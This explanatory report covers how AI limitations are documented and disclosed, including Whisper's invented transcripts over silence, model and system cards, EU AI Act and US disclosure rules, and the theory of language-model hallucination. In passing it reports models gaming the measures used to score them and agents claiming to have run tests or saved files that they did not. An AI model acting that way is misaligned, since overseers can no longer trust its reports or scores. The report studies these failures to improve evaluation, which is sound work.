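# Documenting the Limitations of AI Systems and Using Them to Plan Mitigations

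## What is a documented limitation, and who is it written for?

A limitation of an AI system is a condition under which the system is known or expected to perform worse than its users need, or under which its performance is unknown. For example, a speech recogniser may fail on strong accents, or a diagnostic model may have no test results for children. Developers have had standard formats for recording limitations since about 2018, when researchers at Google, Microsoft and several universities proposed documents to accompany datasets and trained models. Organisations that use AI systems may also keep their own records. The purpose of these documents is to let readers choose another tool or put a check in place before a weakness harms anyone.

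For example, Whisper, a speech-to-text model that OpenAI released in September 2022, transcribes speech accurately, but during silences it sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview recordings through it. One speaker, retelling a fairy tale, trailed off after "Cinderella danced with the prince and", and the transcript continued with "Thank you for watching!" Other transcripts contained made-up names, illnesses and acts of violence. The behaviour has persisted through several versions of the model. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Zolkepli still found it in whisper-large-v3, which users download roughly 4.6 million times a month.

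This is usually called hallucination, meaning output stated as fact that is false or that the source material given to the model does not support. A transcription tool's source is the audio, so any text it produces from a recording without speech counts as hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) applies this test. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups of people, and it often comes from the training data. A flaw can be both hallucination and bias. For example, Koenecke and colleagues found that invented sentences disproportionately affected speakers who leave long pauses, a common symptom of aphasia, the language disorder that often follows a stroke.

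### Limitation, defect, hazard, risk, incident

A defect is a departure from what the maker designed the system to do, and it calls for a repair. A limitation is a shortfall against what users need, and a system that works exactly as designed can have many. The two can be hard to separate in practice. Zolkepli writes that Whisper "is not broken" and soon afterwards calls its behaviour over silence a defect. A clinic that wants to transcribe consultations does not have to settle the question, because the invented text will turn up in its notes either way. Some limitations would hardly count as defects. OpenAI's model card for *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, a short document that accompanies the model, lists speaker diarization (working out who said what) among the abilities OpenAI has not robustly evaluated. That lack of evidence is a limitation for anyone who needs the ability.

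A hazard is a way a limitation could lead to harm in a particular use. On a video channel, a stray "Thank you for watching!" in the captions is a small embarrassment. Koenecke and colleagues point out that the same behaviour could add a drug nobody prescribed to a patient's record in a hospital, or attribute words to a defendant who never spoke them in a courtroom. A provider could describe every limitation of its model and still miss most of the hazards, because they depend on uses it has never seen.

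Article 3 of the EU AI Act, which contains the law's definitions, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It doesn't define limitation, defect or hazard, so usage of those words varies. Koenecke and colleagues found that roughly 1% of transcripts contained invented passages. To work out its risk, a hospital would also need to know how often such a passage would survive into a patient's file, and what harm a wrong drug in that file could do.

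An incident is an event that has already happened. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or to certain other grave outcomes. The transcripts that Koenecke and colleagues collected are evidence of a limitation, not an incident, because the researchers fed archived interviews to the tool and nobody's treatment or liberty depended on the result. If a patient took the wrong dose because of a sentence like those in the transcripts, that would be an incident for the hospital, and somebody would presumably ask whether the limitation had been documented beforehand.

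### From limitation to residual risk

Planners start from the limitation and identify the hazard it creates in a particular use. A mitigation is a measure that makes the resulting harm less likely or less severe. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the mitigation is in place, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

For the clinic, the limitation is that the tool writes text over silence, and the hazard is a false statement in a patient's notes. The clinic can use a detector to pass only the stretches containing a voice to the model, filter out phrases that Whisper is known to invent, have the doctor check each note from memory before signing it, or use a retrained model. Zolkepli's best retrained version wrote words over 1 of 42 clips (2.4%) of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room, while the original did so over 26 (61.9%). On a larger pool of real recordings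 without a voice, the same retrained version still wrote words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%. A clinic that included only the first pair of figures in its plan would wrongly think the problem was almost solved.

Even the worse figure is only a rate of behaviour. Residual risk also depends on how much silence the consultations contain and how often the doctor catches the error. A mitigation can also introduce a limitation of its own. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper that a group called Mesolitica had trained on audio without speech so that it would learn to stay quiet. It produced words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of phrases that people had spoken, against 69.8% for the untuned model, and it returned nothing for 58% of clips containing repeated speech. A clinic that adopted it would get fewer invented symptoms but more missing ones, and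 would have to work through the whole sequence again for the omissions.

### Provider, deployer and operator

The provider is the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market. The deployer puts the system to use in its own work, as a hospital does. The operator is the person who works with the outputs: here, the doctor with a draft note on the screen. (Readers who turn to the EU AI Act should know that it uses "operator" quite differently, as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain.)

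Real supply chains are often longer. Fortune (2024) reported that medical centres were rushing to adopt consultation tools based on OpenAI's Whisper model, although OpenAI had warned against using it in "high-risk domains". If a separate company builds such a tool, the Act calls that company a downstream provider. OpenAI's warning then has to pass through the company and the medical centre before it can reach a doctor.

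Only the provider can know how it made the model, including the training data, the tests it ran and the changes between versions. Outsiders get only what it chooses to publish, and the training-data section of the Whisper card reads "No information provided". It is much harder for the provider to know where the model ends up. OpenAI concedes in the card that nobody can restrict a model to its intended uses once it is released, and it urges users to evaluate the model in their own setting before deploying it.

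The deployer knows that setting. According to *Recital 93* of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, deployers can identify significant risks that nobody foresaw during development because they have more precise knowledge of the context and of the people likely to be affected. A stroke clinic knows that many of its patients pause for a long time between words. It also knows, or can find out, what software it runs, which can affect the safeguards available to it. OpenAI's card shows users how to set a threshold at which Whisper should treat a passage as containing no speech, but Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program for running models in production, does not offer that option. A deployer that relies on the documented safeguard may therefore not have it, and the provider has no means of noticing.

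The operator, such as a doctor who has just seen a patient, knows what happened in the room. Until the memory fades, the doctor can tell that a plausible sentence about a family illness was invented. Later readers of the file cannot tell this from the text alone, which is why Zolkepli considers a plausible sentence transcribed from silence worse than an error message. But the doctor sees one note at a time and cannot tell whether a strange sentence is a fluke or part of a pattern. The patient was also in the room but may never see the transcript.

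### The documents and their readers

No single document could serve all these people, and several types have grown up over the years.

| Document | What it describes | Who writes it | Who mainly reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | The dataset's creators | Developers choosing data |
| Model card | A trained model | The model's developer | Other developers, organisations considering the model, policymakers |
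| System card | A released model or product, with its testing and safeguards | The developer | Outside experts, customers, regulators |
| Instructions for use | A system as supplied for its intended purpose | The provider | The deployer |
| Limitations register | A system as one organisation uses it | Usually the deployer | The people who run, check and audit it there |

The datasheet came first. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A small imperfection in a capacitor may be harmless in one circuit and serious in another, so the manufacturer describes the part and the engineer judges whether it suits the circuit. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to inform users in the same way, by answering questions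 about the dataset's purpose, composition, collection and upkeep. The "Uses" section covers both limitations and mitigations, with questions about which tasks the data should not be used for, whether anything in its composition could lead to unfair treatment, and what a future user could do to mitigate the harm.

Gebru and colleagues also wanted the questions to make creators think early enough to change what they were doing, an aim that is easy to forget now that documentation has become a matter of compliance. They therefore opposed automating the process and worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also dropped a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, having found that product teams tended to avoid such questions when they were grouped together. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. Public platforms now host more than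 two million models and datasets, and writing cards for them by hand does not scale. The paper presents a benchmark for software that drafts the cards. Such software may well give readers fuller documents, but it does little to prompt the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted from creators.

Model cards followed within the year. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) responded to a series of cases in which systematic errors became known only after a model was in use and the people it had failed complained. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition could not detect her face. The paper proposed a one- or two-page record that reports a model's performance separately for different groups and conditions, so that people would be less likely to use a model where it was a poor fit.

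"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template that places limitations under several headings, none of them called "limitations". Under "out-of-scope uses", which is modelled on warning labels for food and toys, the developer names applications to avoid and, if possible, points to a more suitable model. Under "factors", the developer lists the groups and conditions that might affect performance and those the tests covered, and explains any difference. "Caveats and recommendations" covers anything else, such as groups missing from the test data. The sample card for a smile detector lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use. It also records a gap in the evaluation, which does not cover race or skin type, although earlier research had linked these to unequal error rates.

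OpenAI's card for Whisper has a section on "Performance and Limitations", which states that transcripts may include text nobody spoke and that accuracy varies by language, accent and demographic group. The card advises against high-risk uses in a separate section, "Evaluated Use". Neither passage mentions silence, so a reader at the stroke clinic would have to learn from Koenecke and colleagues that long pauses are the condition to watch for.

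Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would reach a wide range of readers, including software developers, policymakers, and people affected by a model, who might use its card to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that the format serves practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they recommended using outside audits and user feedback alongside it.

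A model card also leaves out the system in which the model is used. Meta made this argument when it introduced system cards in 2022, according to *AI System Disclosures* (2024) by the US telecommunications agency NTIA. The same image classifier can help to flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, and its errors have different consequences in each. OpenAI told NTIA that a system's effects also depend on measures such as access controls and monitoring for abuse, which a description of the model alone would omit.

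Unlike all of these, instructions for use have one definite audience. Under the EU AI Act, the provider writes them for the deployer. According to *Recital 72*, they are meant to help deployers choose the right system and use it correctly. They should cover the system's limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, with examples where appropriate, in terms suited to what the deployer can be expected to know. The binding rules are in *Article 13*, which applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

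The limitations register is a list the deployer maintains of the limitations of the system in use, with the evidence, consequences, mitigation and a named owner for each. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024) relays a similar proposal, that deployers record what they deployed, what changed between development and deployment, any issues they met, and their procedures for investigating incidents. The stroke clinic could record details in its register that OpenAI had no way of putting in a model card: that its patients pause often, that its software lacks the silence threshold, and which doctor or manager must address the problem.

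## What must developers disclose about limitations, and what do they disclose in practice?

Nearly every widely used open model now has a model card, and most of the cards include some safety information. Far fewer include test results that would help a reader judge where the model fails.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models as of January 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anybody can download the model and build on it without the developer's knowledge. The model card may be the only warning such a user gets. Of the 500 models, 498 (99.6%) had a card and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields.

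Keyword counts make the documentation look better than it is. To see which risks the cards covered, Chae and colleagues searched them for keywords based on the risk categories of NIST, the US standards institute. They found at least one keyword on information security in 288 cards, on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and on harmful bias in 183. A developer who writes one sentence about bias is counted the same as one who publishes error rates for ten groups. The safety sections were often general disclaimers, for example that the model "may generate harmful content". Their writers did not describe the test behind the warning, the failures they had seen, or the conditions under which the safeguards fail, such as role-play or a conversation that escalates over several turns. Someone building a homework tutor for children would still have to find out how often the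 model generates harmful content and what triggers it.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded how well 100 Hugging Face model cards covered 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics, mostly in detail. About 65% covered safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias. Many cards mentioned limitations, but few discussed them in depth.

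The same was true a few years ago. Liang and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32,000 cards, in a study that Mamirov and colleagues took as their precedent. They found that developers filled in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often, and the section on training most consistently. The 75.2% that Chae and colleagues found is weak evidence that practice has improved since then, because they studied only the most popular models, while Liang and colleagues studied a broad range.

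Even careful readers have trouble comparing cards because section names vary. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the documents they collected, including 97 for usage information. A hospital comparing five models on a single weakness may have to look under a different heading in each card.

### Do popular models have better cards?

Chae and colleagues found no sign that users demand better documentation of the models they use most. In their sample of 500 models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many such keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few.

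In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 66,909 Hugging Face models and found that cards for the top 10% by downloads had a median length of 451 words, roughly twice that of cards for the bottom 80%. This appears to contradict Chae and colleagues' result, but both can be true. Chae and colleagues examined only popular models, while Wu and colleagues compared popular models with obscure ones. The two studies also measured different things. A card can be long because it has installation instructions, and the popular models' cards did contain more sample code and links to papers.

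Wu and colleagues then read 18 popular cards more closely. Seventeen included sample code, while a keyword search found a passage on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. The number that actually describe limitations may be lower, because a passage on intended use alone was enough to count. As an example of good practice, they cite the card for Stable Diffusion v1-4, an image generator, which has passages on misuse, out-of-scope use, limitations and bias. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but it suggests that even developers with popular cards treat documenting limitations as optional.

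Mamirov and colleagues attribute the thin documentation largely to incentives. Good documentation takes staff time and can give information to competitors, and the people who know about a weakness often work on a different team from those who write for the public. Hardly anyone outside the company can check the result. Developers also tend not to update the documents when they change the model, so a model card that was accurate at release may be wrong a few months later.

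Developers often train a new model on text that an older model produced, or on an older model's judgements of which answers are good. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose these influences in any standard way. Without that information, a company that finds an odd pattern of refusals in its model cannot tell whether the pattern came from an older model, or whether switching to a related model would help.

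Warnings about unsuitable uses may also have no binding force. Only 106 of the 500 models (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, a list of uses that the developer forbids or restricts. Most (61.4%) came with a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which grants broad rights to use the model for any purpose. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate list of forbidden uses conflicts with such a licence and would be hard to enforce. Alibaba had published a usage policy for Qwen, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but did not refer to it in the cards or the licences. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that gives the model's ancestry, the influences on its behaviour and the results of safety tests. They also want rules that set a minimum for every developer, since popular models evidently do not always meet one.

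### How the largest developers word their limitations

The leading companies publish much more. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documentation for five leading models in late 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation had the most extensive sections on safety evaluation, with results from outside organisations that had tried to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 documentation had the most detailed reporting on the whole system, including the risks of letting the model act on its own and the model's tendency to game the measures its developers use to score it.

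Mamirov and colleagues also built an automated scoring system and ran it on 50 models. For each topic, a program searched the web for documentation, and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft earned about 80% of the available points, while most providers earned less than 60%. Documentation of hallucination was worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 124 of the 200 available points. The whole exercise cost less than $3, but the scores are rough, since a lost point may only mean that the search missed a document.

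The scoring scheme reflects the purpose of long system cards. It gives 20% of the marks to "critical risk", which includes biological weapons and cyberattacks, and has no heading for limitations as such. Governments and safety researchers need to know about these severe dangers, but a law firm that wants to know how often a model invents court decisions may have to run its own test even after reading a very long card.

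The wording of a limitation matters as well as the length of the document. In its November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that the model might have some of the general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucination. That is true of every language model, so it cannot help a buyer choose between two of them or decide what to check. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for the reasoning version than for o3, an earlier model. A company already using o3 could act on that figure, but one new to both models would also need the actual error rate and the kinds of question OpenAI had tested, because hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions.

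Developers can report a measured limitation in one sentence. A clinic would learn more from a sentence giving Zolkepli's count of how often Whisper wrote words over recordings of an empty room than from the general warning in OpenAI's model card.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act separately requires developers to describe the limitations of complete systems and those of the general-purpose models on which companies build them.

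Article 13 covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help decide who receives welfare benefits. A provider could not satisfy it with a sentence about general limitations. In the instructions for use, the provider must state:

- the level of accuracy that it tested and that the deployer can expect, with the metrics it used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level;
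- the known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific people or groups on whom the deployer is to use it;
- the measures for human oversight, including those that help the deployer to interpret the output.

If Whisper were a high-risk system, OpenAI would have to give an accuracy figure and name silence as a circumstance that affects accuracy. Article 13 still leaves providers a good deal of discretion. It sets no minimum accuracy, and the words "where appropriate" let providers judge when they need to give results for separate groups. A provider that tests little will also know of few limitations, although the word "foreseeable" should limit how much it benefits from not knowing.

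No provider has to comply yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and a year later for systems in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A July 2026 amendment postponed the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028. Until then, a deployer that wants this information has to get it by contract.

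Article 53, on general-purpose models, has applied since August 2025. It requires a model's provider to give documentation to any company that intends to build the model into an AI system, so that the company can gain a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". This should help warnings reach companies along a long supply chain. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, input and output formats and training data, but it doesn't list known failures or error rates. A provider could supply every listed item and still leave the company with little idea of when the model fails, though it would then be hard to argue that the company had gained a good understanding. The provider doesn't have to give this documentation to the public, so a patient or a journalist may never see it.

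Article 53 also exempts providers of free and open-source models from this duty, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. Many of the permissively licensed models that Chae and colleagues surveyed would presumably qualify. They also note that duties to disclose safety risks fall mainly on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations in the EU, or 10^26 in California. The great majority of models on Hugging Face are far smaller, so disclosure remains largely voluntary for the models with the least detailed model cards.

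### US state laws and federal purchasing

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, focuses on catastrophic risk. It requires developers of frontier models to publish each model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that regularly put invented drugs into medical records could do a lot of harm and still fall far below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on severe harm from frontier models.

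Colorado's approach was closer to the EU's. Its 2024 AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers a statement of the systems' known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, including risks of discrimination. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, before this duty took effect.

The federal government can ask for information as a customer. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies in memorandum M-26-04 to obtain documents from language model vendors, including an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, and a model, system or data card. This may help an agency that knows what to look for. But 498 of the 500 models in the survey by Chae and colleagues already had a card, and an agency that asks only for a card could receive one of the general disclaimers described in that survey.

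### The 31 attributes: a disclosure rule for hospital software

The most specific American requirement applies to the software hospitals and doctors use to keep patient records. It took effect in January 2025 and ends on 28 December 2026. Few governments have tried anything so detailed, and the reasons for ending it are relevant to every other document in this section.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified products. In January 2024, ONC finalised a rule, HTI-1, that added a condition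 to certification. If the software came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score, the developer had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the attributes included who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patient population, its known risks and limits, the data behind it, the method and results of validation, and the plans for maintenance and monitoring. Developers also had to carry out risk management. These requirements were close to the full model card that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed, and were backed by a federal programme.

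ONC expected hospitals to use the information to choose better tools. It estimated that, for sepsis alone, switching to more sensitive models could save up to $3 billion over ten years.

#### The agency's reasons for removal

In December 2025, less than a year after the first products with the attributes reached hospitals, ASTP/ONC (the office's name at the time) proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would remove the requirement. The office gave several reasons in the proposal.

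Software developers had told the office that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes while caring for patients. The office knew of no public evidence that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one, or that patient care had improved, for instance because a hospital had removed an untested algorithm or tested one on its own patients. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals and clinicians decide whether to use a tool. It also believed that the savings it had predicted were not materialising.

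Another reason was unequal treatment, since ONC's authority covered only the developers in its certification programme, while other companies sold similar AI tools to hospitals without that duty. The developers called this "simply unacceptable". Healthcare Dive reported that Michael Lipinski, a policy director at ONC, made the same argument at a meeting of its advisory committee.

The office also cited the burden on developers and the effect on innovation, as well as an executive order. The order, issued in January 2025, required agencies to review rules connected with the previous administration's AI policy and revise those that conflicted with the new one. The office wrote that removing the attributes would comply with the order, so it would have had grounds to reconsider the requirement even if hospitals had been reading the attributes regularly.

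#### The reply from critics

In a February 2026 letter to the health department, the California Department of Justice (2026) objected to the removal, calling it "a step backwards for accountability". WEDI, a health-technology industry group, also opposed changes to this part of the certification rules, according to TechTarget. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some of these comments argued that hospital governance, procurement and safety teams needed the attributes, and that the clinician on a night shift had never been the main reader. They said these teams could ask for the attributes before buying a tool and later compare its performance with what the vendor had promised.

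ONC finalised the rule in October 2026. It had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, as Healthcare Dive reported at the time, but removed only 14. It revised seven others and left 39 intact (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The final rule still removed the source attributes and the risk-management duty. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC acknowledged in the rule that transparency had value but again cited clinicians' lack of use and the cost of compliance. It added that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

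The health department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, including many changes unrelated to AI, so it is not an estimate of what the attributes cost.

#### How good is the evidence on each side?

The office's claim about clinicians is plausible, and Nonalgorithmic, a critic of the removal, accepts it. But the claim comes from an interested party, the EHR Association, whose members make health-record software and had to supply the attributes. ASTP/ONC cites a letter from the association in the proposal. The EHR Association (2026) later welcomed the final rule for adopting a number of its recommendations.

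The claim about administrators is weaker. A hospital committee that reads a validation report and decides against a sepsis alert has no reason to publish its decision. Evidence that anyone opened the attributes, if there is any, would be in the records of hospitals and software companies. After less than a year, one would therefore expect little public evidence whether or not committees were using them. The office could have asked a sample of hospitals for their purchasing records before concluding that its assumption was wrong, but it cites no such inquiry in its reasons.

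The requirement's defenders also lack evidence of its effect. Nonalgorithmic makes a good argument for why a purchasing committee would want the attributes, but it names no hospital that turned down or withdrew a tool because of them. After nearly two years of the national requirement, neither the office nor its critics can say how often the information changed a decision.

Part of the trouble may be where ONC put the information. Pennic describes the requirement as an interface that showed the attributes to clinicians at the point of care. A purchasing committee works months earlier and needs the same facts in a form it can compare across vendors and attach to a contract. If the committee was the main audience, ONC could have kept the content and changed where it was delivered. ONC could also have settled the factual dispute by requiring a simple count of how often anyone opened the attributes.

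It is also unclear whether the remaining rules fill the gap. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in health-record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. For those tools, the rule against discrimination is the only federal minimum requirement left. Because that rule addresses unfair treatment, it may not cover a sepsis alert that performs equally poorly for all patients.

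Nonalgorithmic compares the removal with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. A vendor's description of its own product would probably not include such a figure. However, WISeR is a scheme for approving payment, and the case does not show that the source attributes would have revealed the problem. It is better evidence for keeping records of what a system does after it goes into use.

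Hospitals can still ask for the information, but after 28 December vendors will be free to refuse. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement, to require new answers whenever the model is updated, and to monitor the tool themselves, since the developer will no longer have a federal duty to do so. A large hospital with lawyers and an AI committee may manage this, but a small one will have less power to insist.

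## Why do language models hallucinate, and how should the rate be stated?

A buyer who gets a hallucination rate from a vendor still has to work out what it means. "Hallucination" covers several kinds of failure that require different checks, and a developer can compute very different rates from the same test results.

### Kinds of hallucination

The most familiar kind of hallucination is a false statement about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's own PhD dissertation. Each model gave a plausible title and a year, all of them wrong. ChatGPT came closest, naming the right university (Carnegie Mellon) and a year that was off by one.

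Invented citations do more damage than other false statements about the world because readers take a reference as a sign that somebody has checked the claim. They are quick to catch, since anyone can look up whether an article or a court decision exists. A real article cited for a claim it does not support takes longer to catch, because somebody has to read the article.

Output can also conflict with text the user supplied. Researchers often call this intrinsic hallucination, and call falsehoods about the outside world extrinsic hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question and has only one D.

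Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey to look for a broader version of this failure in legal work. A model reads case documents and writes memos or similar papers. Other language models then search those papers for statements that contradict the documents, attribute material to them that they don't contain, or make specific claims about the case that they don't support. A true statement can fail this test, such as a correct date that the model adds from memory but that isn't in the documents. The test also ignores citations to case law and statutes, so a memo that relies on a non-existent court decision could pass.

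Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, may also report that they ran a test or saved a file when they did not. Detecting this requires comparing the report with the state of the computer, because neither a reference book nor the supplied documents would reveal it. In several of its agent tests, Artificial Analysis uses software to confirm that every file listed in the agent's final report exists. In another, the grader checks the work against a list of requirements, using both the changes to the files and the agent's final answer. Some of the tests also let the agent declare a task impossible, which is equivalent to answering "I don't know".

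Many people object to the word "hallucination". Kalai and colleagues keep it but note that the behaviour differs fundamentally from human hallucination, which is perceptual. Some critics prefer "confabulation", the medical term for filling gaps in memory with invented details, without intending to deceive. Some philosophers prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for its truth.

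The definitions also differ, which matters more for documentation. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. Another common definition is output with no basis in the training data or the prompt. A model that repeats a conspiracy theory from its training data is hallucinating under OpenAI's definition but not under the other.

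### Why error-free training text would still produce errors

Kalai and colleagues, three at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, explain hallucination separately for each of the two stages of building a model. In pretraining, the model learns to assign probabilities to text by imitating an enormous collection of it, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant.

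The argument about pretraining assumes an ideal case in which the training text contains no errors, so it is not obvious that the model would ever make one. A model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting passages it had memorised. But pretraining aims to produce a model that imitates the language as a whole, and either of these models would do that poorly.

Kalai and colleagues link writing text to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Suppose that somebody prepares a test in which half of the statements come from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. A base model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to label a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues then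 prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does.

The proof covers the two mistakes a model can make when judging statements. If it wrongly accepts some errors, each of them has a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|, so the model will write them at least that often. If it wrongly rejects some valid statements, those statements fall below the cut-off and make up some share of the training text. A calibrated model puts about the same share of its own output below the cut-off. There are few valid statements, and each one down there has a tiny probability, so they can account for only a little of that output and most of it must be errors. The factor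 of 2 appears because each type of mistake can occur on only half of the test.

A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percentage point. If the model misjudges 10% of the statements in the test, it will give wrong answers at least 19% of the time, provided δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ usually is small after pretraining. If it were large, simply rescaling the probabilities above the cut-off would improve the model's score on its training objective, so training tends to make δ small.

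Given this result, explaining why models hallucinate means identifying which statements are hard to judge. Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns. OpenAI compares the harder cases to sorting photographs of pets by the animal's birthday. No algorithm could do that well, however many photographs it was trained on, because nothing in the picture reveals the date.

### Facts that appear only once

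For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues can estimate the error rate from the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, a base model should get wrong at least about 20% of birthdays.

This reasoning is based on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much remains unseen, and doesn't assume that the model forgets whatever it has read only once. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them were of species seen only once. Turing's method puts the chance that the next bird will be of a new species at about 20%. Similarly, if a large share of the facts in the training data appear only once, many more probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess at those. Einstein's birthday appears many times, while an obscure person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never.

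The exact bound subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples the correction is almost 12 percentage points, which would reduce a minimum of 20% to about 8%. With a hundred million it is about 1.5 points. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated method has an error rate close to the share of once-only facts, so the estimate is fairly tight.

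Rare facts are only one source of error. DeepSeek-V3 probably miscounted the Ds because models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out first and counts them reliably. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text and do worse on questions unlike anything in it.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training is meant to remove confident falsehoods, and it does remove some, including common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues argue that others survive because of how models are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In OpenAI's example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses 10 September has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that abstains has no chance. Over thousands of questions, the model that guesses gets the higher score, so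 tuning models to do well on such tests tends to produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The other, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Their proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would set a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but this must be a slip, because its formula gives 3.)

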